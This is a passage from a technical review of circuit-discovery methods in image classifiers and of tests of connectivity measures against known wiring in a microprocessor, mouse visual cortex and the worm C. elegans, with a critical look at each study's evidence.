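The first step favours units that influence many others. The sweeps replace them with units that strongly influence the rest of the circuit.

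With two layers, a new selection never lowers the total score between the selected units, so the process must stop unless there are ties. With three or more layers, the published steps do not guarantee this, because each step considers only one neighbouring layer. Suppose k is 1 and the last layer's selected unit is x. The backward sweep selects a, the strongest source of x, and then p, the strongest source of a. But p may influence another unit, b, more than it influences a. The forward sweep then selects b, followed by y, the unit that b influences most. If a similar chain leads from y back to x, the selection alternates forever. Rajaram and colleagues report no such failure, and counting the scores to both neighbouring layers at every step would prevent it.

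The selection also depends on the scale of each unit, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. But it doubles the unit's incoming scores, so the forward sweep is more likely to select that unit. Dividing each score by the norm of the later unit's map would remove this effect.

Changing k does not seem to alter the circuits much. Rajaram and colleagues ran the selection from scratch at each size and compared the units in successive circuits by Jaccard similarity, which never fell below 0.85. For circuits with 50 and 55 units per layer, a similarity of 0.85 would mean that about 48 of the 50 units stayed in the larger circuit.

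### Recovering the car circuit

The researchers first tried the method on the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand. They used 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and set k to 5. The method selected 15 units across mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d, including all four from the original circuit (three in mixed4b and the car unit in mixed4c).

Five units picked at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include all three original units less than once in two million attempts. But random selection is a weak baseline, because units for wheels and windows are probably among the most active on car photographs. Rajaram and colleagues don't report whether ranking by activation alone would have found them. The agreement with the hand-traced circuit is also not fully independent, since the gradient of an active unit contains the same weights that Olah and colleagues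 read.

The results for mixed4d are harder to reconcile with the hand tracing, which found the car signal there mainly in dog units. Rajaram and colleagues describe all five units they found in this layer as selective for cars, and they show the images that activate each one most. The hand tracing may have overlooked some units that favour cars. The scores can't resolve the disagreement, because they come only from car photographs and don't measure how a unit responds to dogs.

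The researchers also tested the car circuit by replacing activations along every path in it with activations from a picture of bananas, then measuring how much the output probabilities changed on photographs of sports cars. Intervening on the circuit had a larger effect than intervening on units chosen by weight, by attribution to the car categories in the output, or at random. This is a useful check because activations from a real picture are more realistic than zeros. However, a large change in the output on car photographs does not show that the intervention left the recognition of other objects intact.

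### Composite images with known parts

To test for specific effects, Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish. Each image shows objects from two ImageNet categories, shrunk and placed without overlap on a plain background. Ten concepts, such as tabby cat, pajama, joystick and loafer, are paired to form 20 classes, such as "tabby-pajama". They made 3,000 training images per class and fine-tuned InceptionV1 to name the pair.

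They then traced a circuit for each concept through the last three layers, using 25 images that contained two examples of it, such as two tabbies. To test a circuit, they used an intervention they call edge pruning:

1. Run the network normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again, setting the circuit's units in the first of the three layers to zero.
3. Compute the second layer from these altered activations.
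4. Restore every second-layer unit outside the circuit to its saved activation, and run the rest of the network.

Edge pruning cuts only the connections from the circuit's first-layer units to its second-layer units. It cuts them all at once, so it can't show which individual connections matter, and it doesn't test any connection to the circuit's third layer.

If a tabby circuit is correct, pruning it should make the network fail on the classes that contain a tabby but not on the others. Accuracy on the tabby classes should still be above zero, because the network can recognise the second object. For example, five classes contain pajamas, so a network that recognised only the pajama in a tabby-pajama image would be right one time in five if it guessed evenly among them. Guessing this way would give an average accuracy of 25% across all combinations of class and missing concept.

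The researchers compared pruning their cross-layer attribution circuits with pruning equally large sets of units chosen at random, by largest weights, or by highest activation. Pruning random units or those with the largest weights had almost no effect. Pruning the most active units clearly reduced accuracy on classes that contain the concept, and pruning the circuits reduced it much more. Both also slightly raised accuracy on the other classes, because the network stopped wrongly predicting classes that contain the pruned concept.

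As expected, after the researchers pruned the sports car circuit, the network responded to images of a sports car with a loafer by giving roughly equal probability to every class that contained a loafer. This is the study's strongest result, since general damage would probably have disrupted loafer recognition too. The probability of the correct class also fell step by step as the researchers pruned larger tabby circuits.

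The comparison with highly active units shows that the gradient helps. The two methods chose largely different units, and many highly active units evidently had little effect on the output. The weight baseline is less informative because taking the units with the largest weights in a layer does not direct the search towards any concept. Olah and colleagues instead started from a unit they knew detected cars and followed its largest weights. No baseline used correlation, so the experiment does not show whether an influence measure finds better circuits than functional connectivity in the strict sense. Testing paths by zeroing them also favours a score that estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero.

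Rajaram and colleagues then traced circuits for whole classes and found that a tabby-pajama circuit shared many units with the separate tabby and pajama circuits. They take this as evidence that the concept circuits combine to form the class circuit. But a tabby-pajama image contains both a tabby and a pajama, so units that respond to either object will be active and can score highly. The circuits would overlap even if the tabby units and pajama units never influenced a common unit.

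The dataset has a known hierarchy of concepts, but the network could have learned a different one. It needs information about both objects to name a class, since either object alone leaves between two and five possibilities. It could get that information from colours or textures that identify a pair, without having a separate group of units for each object or representing "tabby" as such. The original network had already learned all ten concepts as ImageNet categories, which makes separate units likely, and the pruning results suggest that the fine-tuned network uses them. But the correct circuit is unknown, so the experiment can't measure how many of its units the method missed.

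### Misleading text in CLIP

Rajaram and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can misclassify an object that has a written label attached, such as an apple with an "iPod" note on it. The researchers had CLIP classify traffic lights as red or green after adding text that named the wrong colour, and its accuracy was 3%. They traced a circuit for the written words, using photographs of other things overlaid with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light", and removed it. Accuracy rose to 87% after they pruned 6% of the edges in layer 3.

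This experiment used a second intervention, circuit pruning, which sets the circuit's units to zero in every layer and restores all other units to their saved activations. As published, this procedure leaves every unit in the circuit's last layer either at zero or at its saved value, whatever happened in earlier layers. If the rest of the network receives input only from that layer, the result is the same as zeroing the circuit's units in the last layer alone. The experiment therefore shows that some of the selected units carry the misleading text, but it doesn't test any connection between layers.

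The 87% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. The researchers used 50 images to find circuits and 100 to test them, and they describe no separate validation set. They plotted accuracy on adversarial images for three layers and many circuit widths, so they appear to have chosen the best layer and width using the test images. Even without this selection, 87% on 100 images has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Neither problem could account for a rise of 84 points.

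With two possible answers, random guessing would score 50%. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from destroying information of any kind, and only the rest shows that CLIP still recognises the colour of the light. The researchers don't report the pruned model's accuracy on traffic lights without text, or the effect of pruning an equal number of other units. Images with correct text would also have been useful, because a model that read the words and chose the opposite colour would do well on this test.

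### Fixed widths and dependence on the images

Rajaram and colleagues consider their method's main limitation to be that the circuit has a fixed shape. If the car signal does spread out after mixed4c, for example, a width of five is too large for that layer and possibly too small for the next. The method also includes every connection between selected units in neighbouring layers, however low its score.

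Scoring only neighbouring layers suits InceptionV1, where every signal passes through each layer. In a network with residual connections, a channel can score highly just because the network copies it into the next layer, like pass-through features in language models. A direct influence across several layers would not get its own score. Both pruning methods also rely on zeros, which may be unusual values for the units involved.

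The circuit also depends on the chosen images. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied methods that keep a fixed share of the top-scoring units, a family in which they include cross-layer attribution. They ran such methods 1,000 times, each time leaving out about 60% of the images at random, and kept only units that appeared in more than 95% of the runs. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing one image will not change which units they keep. For a digital watch, the units they discarded responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches.

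In ResNet-101, the stable circuits had a peak accuracy of 95% on ImageNet with about a third of the units, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits with 70% of the units. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. The complete network scored 78% on the same measure, which suggests that part of the gain comes from a bias towards the class. The stable circuits also generally changed less than ordinary ones when the researchers repeated the search on different kinds of images of the same class, which is better evidence of stability. Anani and colleagues did not test cross-layer attribution itself.

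### Later work

Cross-layer attribution has held up reasonably well on networks of the same kind. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) compared it with their own method in the last block of ResNet-50, adding and removing connections in order of score. Cross-layer attribution produced slightly steeper curves, which means it ranked influential connections a little better. Kwon et al. mainly object that it merges everything the images have in common into a single circuit.

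The original experiments, however, used small vision models. Later work has moved to transformers and to selecting individual connections. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) classify cross-layer attribution as a method for finding units, because it does not choose which connections between them to keep. They instead patch the connections of a vision transformer one at a time, using activations from a version of the image with the object painted over, and discard each connection whose removal makes little difference.

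They also provide some of the controls missing from the traffic light experiment. In OpenCLIP, attacks using large misleading text succeeded in 39.1% of cases. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits for the text and suppressed their activity along the direction associated with it, which reduced the success rate to 2.8%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and suppressing random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection.

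Their method takes more computation than a gradient score, but on a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, it recovered nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The gradient method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* did little better than removing connections at random. The gradient method estimates effects on the final output, so the result does not carry over directly to scores between neighbouring layers.

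## Vision methods that silence neurons or use concept directions

Cross-layer attribution uses a gradient to estimate how much one unit influences another. Other vision methods silence the earlier unit and measure what changes, or connect something other than single units. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) connects directions in activation space, because a concept can spread over many units. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) connects groups of units. Kwon and colleagues connected single units by silencing them one at a time, and two studies from 2026 studied vision transformers.

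| Study | What it connects | How it scores a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Concept directions in any two layers | How often a small step along the earlier direction moves the later layer towards the later concept |
| Cao and colleagues | Groups of units in adjacent layers | Activation times average gradient |
| Kwon and colleagues | Single units in adjacent layers | Fall in the later unit when the earlier one is silenced, and overlap between their top images |
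| Żukowska and colleagues | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Change in the class score when one connection carries activity from an image without the object |
| Chen and colleagues | Transcoder features in any two layers | Weight times frequency of co-activation |

### Connecting concept directions

Kowal and colleagues start with 50 images of one class, such as tow trucks, and build a graph of concepts as follows:

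1. In the deepest layer under study, group neighbouring image positions with similar activations into regions. Split each region further in the layer before, and continue back to the earliest layer.
2. Cut out each region, blank the rest of the image, and run the cut-out through the network. Clusters of cut-outs with similar activations in a layer are that layer's concepts.
3. For each earlier concept, train a linear classifier to distinguish its cut-outs from random images. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction, v.
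4. For each cut-out of a later concept, check whether a small step along v in the earlier layer would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept's cluster.

If h is the earlier layer's activations, f(h) the later layer's and q the centre of the later cluster, the step brings them closer when

−v · ∇‖f(h) − q‖ > 0

The score is the share of cut-outs that meet this condition. (The published formula leaves out the minus sign, but the explanation beside it requires one.)

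This score measures how consistent an influence is, not how strong. A step that brings all 50 cut-outs slightly closer scores 1, while a step that brings 30 much closer and pushes 20 slightly away scores 0.6. An unrelated direction could also score well by chance, because similar cut-outs tend to respond alike. To guard against this, Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and discard scores that are not statistically significant.

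The direction v may represent more than the concept. The classifier compares cut-outs on a blank background with complete images, so v could partly encode the background. Like any decoder's weights, it could also include components that only cancel noise.

In VGG16, a convolutional network, the method found a layer 9 concept for wheels on a road, with connections from separate layer 8 concepts for wheels and asphalt. Across three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two in the last layer, typically one for the object and one for its background. A graph of four layers took 15 minutes to compute on average, and a graph of every layer took 36 hours.

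Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by subtracting them from the activations, which reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random directions. To test the connections, they averaged the scores along every path from a concept to the class output. The network tended to give higher class scores to cut-outs from concepts with stronger paths. This is weak evidence for any single connection, since a cut-out that shows more of the truck would probably score well on both measures. A stronger test would change one concept and measure the effect on another.

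Unlike a correlation, the score has a direction, and common input alone cannot make it high. Concept directions also suit networks in which concepts share units. But Cao and colleagues point out that the graph doesn't identify which units carry a concept.

### Connecting groups of units

Cao and colleagues define a unit's concept as the 50 image patches that activate it most, taken from images that the network assigns to one class. Starting from the class output, they search the preceding layer for up to 16 "core" units whose removal would most change this set of patches. A layer of 512 units has about 10³⁰ possible sets of 16, too many to test, so they rank units with integrated gradients, which multiplies a unit's activation by its average gradient over 50 steps from zero to the actual activation.

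Averaging can correct the error that a ReLU causes in activation times gradient. If only one source rises from zero, the result is the exact effect of silencing it, so source A in the earlier example would score 0.5 instead of 1. But in the standard version all the sources rise together, and A would still score 1. *NeurFlow* does not make clear in its notation which version it uses.

The ranking can also disagree with the definition of a core unit. If a source adds the same amount to the target on every patch, removing it would lower the target equally everywhere and leave the top 50 patches unchanged. The source is therefore not a core unit, but its integrated gradient could be large. Cao and colleagues tested how well the ranking matches the definition by silencing units and counting how many of the target's top patches changed. For single units, the correlation between the score and this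 count was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and nearly perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It was lower for larger sets of units. Silencing units tests connection scores more directly than the path averages in the concept graph do.

The method handles polysemantic units by sorting each unit's 50 patches into clusters and scoring every source separately for each cluster. Units with similar clusters form a group, and the weight between two groups is the sum of the scores between their units. A unit that responds to both cats and cars can therefore belong to two groups with different connections.

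In one late layer of GoogLeNet, silencing the core units reduced accuracy almost to zero, while silencing the same number of random units had little effect. Cao and colleagues also investigated whether ResNet50 associates flower petals with bees, as an earlier study of image captions had suggested. *NeurFlow* found separate groups of units for petals and green backgrounds, and silencing them changed false "bee" predictions to other classes. Some of these units might also respond to bees, which would produce the same result. But the images whose "bee" score fell most contained these features, which makes the petal explanation more plausible.

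### Silencing single units

Kwon and colleagues' method, Granular Concept Circuits, takes one image and returns several circuits, each meant to represent a different concept in the image. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

Each circuit starts from a root unit, one whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of its activations across the dataset. From there, the search moves forward through the network:

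1. Set the root unit to zero and measure the fall in every unit in the next layer.
2. Keep the units with exceptionally large falls.
3. Of these, keep the units whose most activating images overlap enough with the root's.
4. Repeat from each unit kept, until no unit in the next layer passes both tests.

For a source unit m and a later unit n, the two scores are

sensitivity(m, n) = max(0, fall in n when m is zero) / total of these falls over the next layer

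overlap(m, n) = number of top images that m and n share / number of m's top images

A statistical method for extreme values sets the cut-off for sensitivity by fitting a curve to the upper tail of the scores. Kwon and colleagues recommend starting the tail at the 90th to 95th percentile. Starting as low as the 60th percentile added units but made little difference to the effect of ablating the circuits, perhaps because only a small part of the network matters for any one image. The cut-off for overlap is the average overlap across all units in the next layer.

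Silencing measures the actual effect of removing a unit, so it avoids the gradient's errors at a ReLU. But the sensitivity formula gives a score of zero when silencing a source makes a later unit more active, so the circuits omit inhibition. The scores are also relative to each source, so falls in activation of 2, 1 and 1 give the same scores (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25) as falls of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. A source that barely affects the next layer can therefore appear to have a strong connection.

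This may explain why cross-layer attribution did slightly better when Kwon and colleagues deleted and inserted connections in order of score. Dividing by each source's total makes scores from different sources hard to compare. Without that division, silencing should rank connections at least as well as a gradient, which only estimates the effect of silencing.

### Ablations and the user study

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues ablated all the units in them and recorded the network's average logit on 100 ImageNet images. For comparison, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random or from outside the circuits.

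| Network | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random units ablated | Units outside ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 15.7 | 16.1 |
| ResNet101 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| VGG19 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 19.0 | 19.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Mean | 18.2 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 16.6 |

Ablating the circuits had by far the largest effect in the two ResNets, but in MobileNetV3 it lowered the logit by only about two points more than ablating random units did. In three transformers, ablating the circuits reduced average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while ablating random units reduced it to 72.8%.

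The units in the circuits clearly matter, but this could be mostly because the search starts from root units that are unusually active on the image. Rajaram and colleagues found that removing highly active units does considerable damage by itself. Ablating the same number of the most active units for comparison would show whether following connections adds anything. Ablating whole units also gives little evidence about the connections between them.

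Kwon and colleagues also showed circuits to 33 people, who rated them on a scale of 1 to 5. The circuits averaged 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for capturing what several images had in common. Over 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the concept graphs of Kowal and colleagues.

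Participants approved of the connections partly because the overlap filter had already removed those between units with dissimilar top images. They judged units by the images that activate them, so they could find the remaining connections sensible even if the filter had removed many that the network uses.

### What the overlap filter removes

Kwon and colleagues added the filter because they found that silencing one unit can strongly affect another unit with an unrelated meaning. They call such connections spurious and attribute them to the network's non-linearity. They argue that these connections are hard to interpret and could misrepresent how units are related.

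If silencing one unit lowers another's activation on an image, the first influences the second on that image, whatever their top images show. A connection can therefore be real even if it is hard to interpret. The overlap score is closer to functional connectivity because it measures whether two units tend to be highly active on the same inputs. Combining the scores excludes pairs that share top images only because of common input, but it also excludes pairs in which one unit measurably influences the other and their top images differ.

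This could be a problem for concepts built from parts. Suppose a later unit responds to cars, and three earlier units all pass the sensitivity test. If the average overlap is 4%, the filter might work like this:

| Earlier unit | Its top images | Overlap with the car unit | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-shaped outlines | Mostly cars | 50% | Yes |
| Wheels | Mostly bicycles, some cars | 6% | Yes |
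| Windows | Mostly buildings | 1% | No |

The car unit depends on the window unit, but the filter removes the connection because windows are most prominent in pictures of buildings. It keeps the connection from wheels because the cut-off is only the average. The filter therefore favours concepts that persist from layer to layer, but it doesn't rule out all concepts built from parts. Kwon and colleagues use the average because a stricter cut-off could remove valid connections, especially between polysemantic units.

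Starting from a single root adds to this tendency. Even if both connections survived, the wheel circuit and the window circuit would lead separately to the car unit. A researcher would have to merge the circuits to see that the car unit combines the two.

The paper's examples fit this pattern, with each concept becoming more specific along the circuit but remaining recognisably the same. In a circuit from a peacock image, early units respond to blue in general and later ones to blue scales and decorative blue patterns. A circuit from a cauliflower image follows round shapes, and one from a bird image follows red and orange.

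Methods without the overlap filter have found concepts built from different concepts, such as wheels and asphalt in the tow truck graph. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how the vision models CLIP and DINO recognise icons for abstract concepts. They traced "angry" back to features for concrete things such as fire and faces, and their interventions indicated that such intermediate features contribute to recognising the abstract concepts. Most pictures that strongly activate a fire feature probably have nothing to do with anger, so an overlap filter might well remove the connection between the two.

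These examples are only suggestive, because the researchers chose them for display and used different networks. A direct test would be to run Kwon and colleagues' search with and without the filter, then cut the connections the filter excludes and, for comparison, an equal number of the connections it keeps, matched for sensitivity. If both cuts did similar damage, the filter would be excluding connections that the network uses.

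The images that activate a unit most can also be misleading about what it detects. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* reports that in vision transformers, the patch where a feature is most active often isn't the one that caused the activity, because attention mixes information across the image. Two features could therefore have similar top patches but depend on different parts of the image.

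### Testing connections in vision transformers

Silencing also works with learned features. In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set one sparse autoencoder feature to zero, rebuilt the layer's activations from the remaining features, and measured the fall in the next layer's features. This avoids silencing all the meanings of a polysemantic unit at once. However, the fall should be measured against a layer rebuilt from every feature, because otherwise it includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

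Żukowska and colleagues object to selecting units at all, because a list of units shows what information a network contains but not how that information travels. Ablating a polysemantic unit also damages every circuit it belongs to, whereas cutting one of its connections leaves its other connections intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in language models, testing whole components made incomplete circuits look more faithful than they were, which supports testing connections instead.

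The Vi-CD method patches connections one at a time, using 128 images of a class and copies of those images with the object painted over. Because the background is the same in both versions, connections that carry only background information tend to drop out.

Vi-CD reduces the number of connections by treating all the attention heads in a layer as having one shared input. This leaves about 2,000 connections in ViT-B, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, so a circuit with a tenth of them has around 200. At similar accuracy, Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times smaller than those from the best gradient method, which used integrated gradients. But Vi-CD must run the network at least once for every connection.

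Vi-CD directly tests whether one component passes the object's signal to another, which a correlation does not. But its circuits do not show which concept a connection carries. Vi-CD treats each MLP block in ViT-B, which contains 3,072 hidden units, as a single component. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their approach with an analysis of individual units.

The circuits also vary with the images. When the researchers repeated the search with different images of the same class, pairs of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share 75% to 89% of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as redundancy in the network. The search probably amplifies this variation, because once it removes one of two interchangeable connections, it has to keep the other.

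They also suppressed the activity of circuits for weapons in OpenCLIP to make it less likely to match harmless images with captions containing words for weapons. This reduced such errors from 11.7% to about 5%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size reduced them to about 9%, so general disruption could account for around two-fifths of the improvement.

### Reading concept circuits from weights

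Chen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 6,144 features on three vision transformers and built two kinds of graph that connect concepts rather than components. One covers the whole model and uses their combined score of weight and co-activation. The other covers a single image, uses activation times gradient, and keeps only the most influential features and connections. For a photograph of a school bus, this second graph links colours and textures to wheels and windows, and those to vehicles and the bus itself.

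Weighting by co-activation is less strict than requiring top images to overlap. A wheel feature and a bus feature count as active together in any picture where both respond, even if the wheel feature responds most strongly to bicycles. The separate weights can also reveal possible shortcuts, such as the one from graffiti to freight cars. A correlation or an overlap filter would probably miss this connection because the two features are seldom active together.

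Chen and colleagues used the single-image graphs to reduce CLIP's confusion of waterbirds on land with landbirds. They traced circuits for images with water and land backgrounds and ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with an ordinary sparse autoencoder raised waterbird accuracy only to 53%, and ablating random active features lowered it to 22%. The choice of features therefore mattered, but the experiment didn't cut any connections between them.

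Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their whole-model graphs do not fully capture causal relations and reflect attention only indirectly. The limited account of attention matters for objects made of parts, such as a bus, because the wheels and windows usually lie in different image patches and only attention can carry information between patches. The weights between transcoder features can show that wheels and windows both support "bus", but they omit the attention step that combines the two.

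## Tests on systems whose wiring is known

Silencing units in a vision model can show that they matter, but nobody has a list of the model's true concept circuits to check a method against. For some other systems, the correct answer is known. Engineers designed every connection in a microchip, electron microscopes can trace the synapses in a piece of brain, and a researcher can choose every weight in a small network by hand. Researchers can apply a connectivity measure to one of these systems and count the measure's mistakes.

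The number of connections a measure gets right depends on whether the known wiring is defined by synapses, weights or measured responses to stimulation, because a measure can match one of these and miss another. It also helps to distinguish precision, the share of reported connections that are real, from recall, the share of real connections that are reported.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

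Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulator that tracks all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran the start of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on the simulator, treated each game as a behaviour, and counted a transistor switching on as a spike.

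"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examines correlations among 64 transistors in a chip running Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet the transistors were strongly coordinated as a group. Shuffled data, in which the transistors are independent, gave badly wrong estimates of how often many of them switch together. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions, so the pattern reveals little about the mechanism.

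Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram but don't report how often the most correlated transistors are wired together. They do give an example of a misleading correlation. The switching rates of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, but none of the five they display is directly involved in setting it. They suspect that the switching rates and the brightness both changed with the stage of the game, which would make this a case of common input.

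For Granger causality, they averaged the activity in five regions of the chip with known functions, and tested whether the past of one region helped predict another. They discuss several of the results, which the chip's design either confirms or contradicts:

| Result of the analysis | The chip's design |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
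| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | Wrong, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong, it does |

These are only the examples they chose to discuss, so the even split is not an error rate. But the table includes both a false connection and a missed one, and someone without the design could not tell these errors from the correct results.

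Finally, they forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Doing this to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, another 200 each stopped two, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors form simple circuits such as adders, and a game may or may not need a particular circuit while it starts up. No transistor is therefore specific to one game, though a neuroscientist might call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

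The damage in this experiment was a real causal effect, and only the label was wrong. The same mistake is possible in an image classifier. If silencing a unit impairs only car recognition, the unit may detect cars or something more general that wasn't needed to recognize the other categories tested.

Jonas and Kording anticipate the objection that brains are not processors. They agree that the two differ greatly and that readers should be sceptical about generalising. But most of the differences they list should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, has no noise and can be recorded completely. They also concede that treating a transistor's switching as a spike may be artificial, and that they recorded the chip only while games were starting up. The narrow range of behaviour is probably the more serious weakness. They think that damaging transistors would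 have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing.

They also set a high standard, wanting the layered explanation that engineering students learn, from transistors to adders to instructions. A method that only listed which parts influence which would fail this standard but still be valuable for tracing a circuit. The Granger results partly fail even the lower standard of listing those influences correctly.

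*A dynamical perspective* (2024) extends the chip study's argument to research on gene regulation, where detailed measurements of single cells often leave the mechanism unexplained. It recommends combining recordings over time with experiments that alter genes. Interpretability researchers can isolate a computation more easily than neuroscientists or gene regulation researchers can, because they choose the network's inputs. The CatFish images, which combine objects from known categories, are one attempt to isolate a computation this way.

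### Correlated neurons in mouse visual cortex

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes MICrONS, a dataset from one mouse. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. This let them compare correlations in activity with physical connections in the same neurons.

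Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, did this for 148 neurons whose outgoing fibres, or axons, had been checked by hand. They compared each neuron with three groups:

- neurons that receive a synapse from it;
- neurons whose receiving branches pass within five micrometres of its axon but have no synapse with it;
- neurons in the same region that its axon never comes near.

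Responses to videos were most correlated for connected pairs, less for the near misses and least for the remaining neurons. The near misses are an important control because axons tend to travel close to neurons with similar responses, and a neuron can only form a synapse with cells its axon reaches. Comparing connected pairs only with random neurons would therefore mix the effect of being nearby with the effect of being connected.

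The relation is reliable on average but is a poor guide to any one connection. Among 6,608 connected pairs, larger synapses went with more similar responses, but the correlation was only 0.032, so response similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. Neurons that received input from the same neuron also had more similar responses than the pairwise rule predicted, so common input may account for some of the high response correlations.

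Ding, Fahey and colleagues then trained a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another over several steps, to classify simple images. Connected units were more correlated after training than before. Removing connections between correlated units reduced accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This is useful evidence for circuit tracing because it tests connections instead of units. It suggests that correlation can help pick out the important connections among equally strong ones. But they counted units as connected only if the weight between them exceeded a threshold, so the result probably doesn't apply to inhibitory connections, which have negative weights.

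### Adding time to the correlations

*CITS* (Biswas, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) infers connections from recordings, using the fact that a neuron's past can affect another neuron's present but not the reverse. It assumes that each neuron's activity depends on recent activity in the network plus independent noise. The method starts by linking every neuron's recent past to every neuron's present. Like the PC algorithm, it then deletes any link whose two ends become independent once other activities are held fixed.

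Suppose neuron A drives B, and B drives C one time step later. A's past correlates with C's present, so a lagged correlation would link A to C. A provides no further information about C once B is held fixed, so CITS deletes that link.

In *State-Dependent Organization of Microscale Functional Circuitry in Visual Cortex*, Biswas, Senevirathne and colleagues (2026) applied CITS to more than 57,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and compared the results with synapses found by electron microscopy. Each figure below is the probability of a synapse between two neurons that the method linked, divided by the probability for pairs it did not link.

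| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| CITS | 3.6 |
| Lagged correlation | 1.6 |
| Granger causality | 1.1 |

CITS did significantly better than the other two, and Granger causality did barely better than chance. But the ratio doesn't measure what share of the linked pairs have a synapse. If 1% of the unlinked pairs had one, only 3.6% of the pairs linked by CITS would. Some of the rest might influence each other through unrecorded neurons, but a researcher could not treat the list as a wiring diagram. The ratio also doesn't show how many real synapses CITS missed, and it could be inflated if the linked and unlinked pairs aren't equally far apart.

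The recordings also fit the assumptions of CITS poorly. If one neuron affects another within a single time step, the data may not show the direction, and CITS then reports a link both ways. Synapses act within milliseconds, but the calcium signals in this study change much more slowly, so many effects will appear simultaneous. Biswas, Sripada and colleagues report that CITS handles unrecorded common inputs if nothing acts within a time step and each step depends only on the one before. A persistent hidden influence such as arousal would generally break the second condition, because it would affect activity across many steps.

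Conclusions about the circuit are less stable than the comparison with synapses might suggest. One version of the abstract of *State-Dependent Organization* describes connections from layer 6 to layer 5 as dominant when the mouse is highly aroused, while another describes layer 4 to layer 5 as the most prominent pathway between layers in that state. The second version also reports that, for 6,597 pairs, the number of synapses predicted the strength of the inferred connection, though less well during high arousal.

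### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

Synapses show where signals could travel, so researchers stimulate neurons to see where signals actually go. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, studied a worm whose wiring diagram is the most complete of any animal's. They used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time in 113 worms, and recorded how the others responded over the next 30 seconds.

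They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310, or 6%. They call these pairs functionally connected, but note that the connections are effective connections, since stimulation measures one neuron's influence on another over every path between them. A separate test identified pairs that reliably showed no response, and many pairs passed neither test.

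Pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to show a response than pairs further apart in the wiring diagram. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response, and some pairs with no direct wiring responded strongly. Randi and colleagues simulated the responses that the wiring diagram should produce, including those over indirect paths. Across all pairs, the simulation predicted response sizes less accurately than the average response did. Agreement remained poor even after they fitted the strength and sign of each connection to their own measurements.

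Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid and reach cells they have no synapse with. The neuron RID activated three types of neuron that were not expected to respond, based on the wiring diagram. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling. A screen of the complete atlas found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

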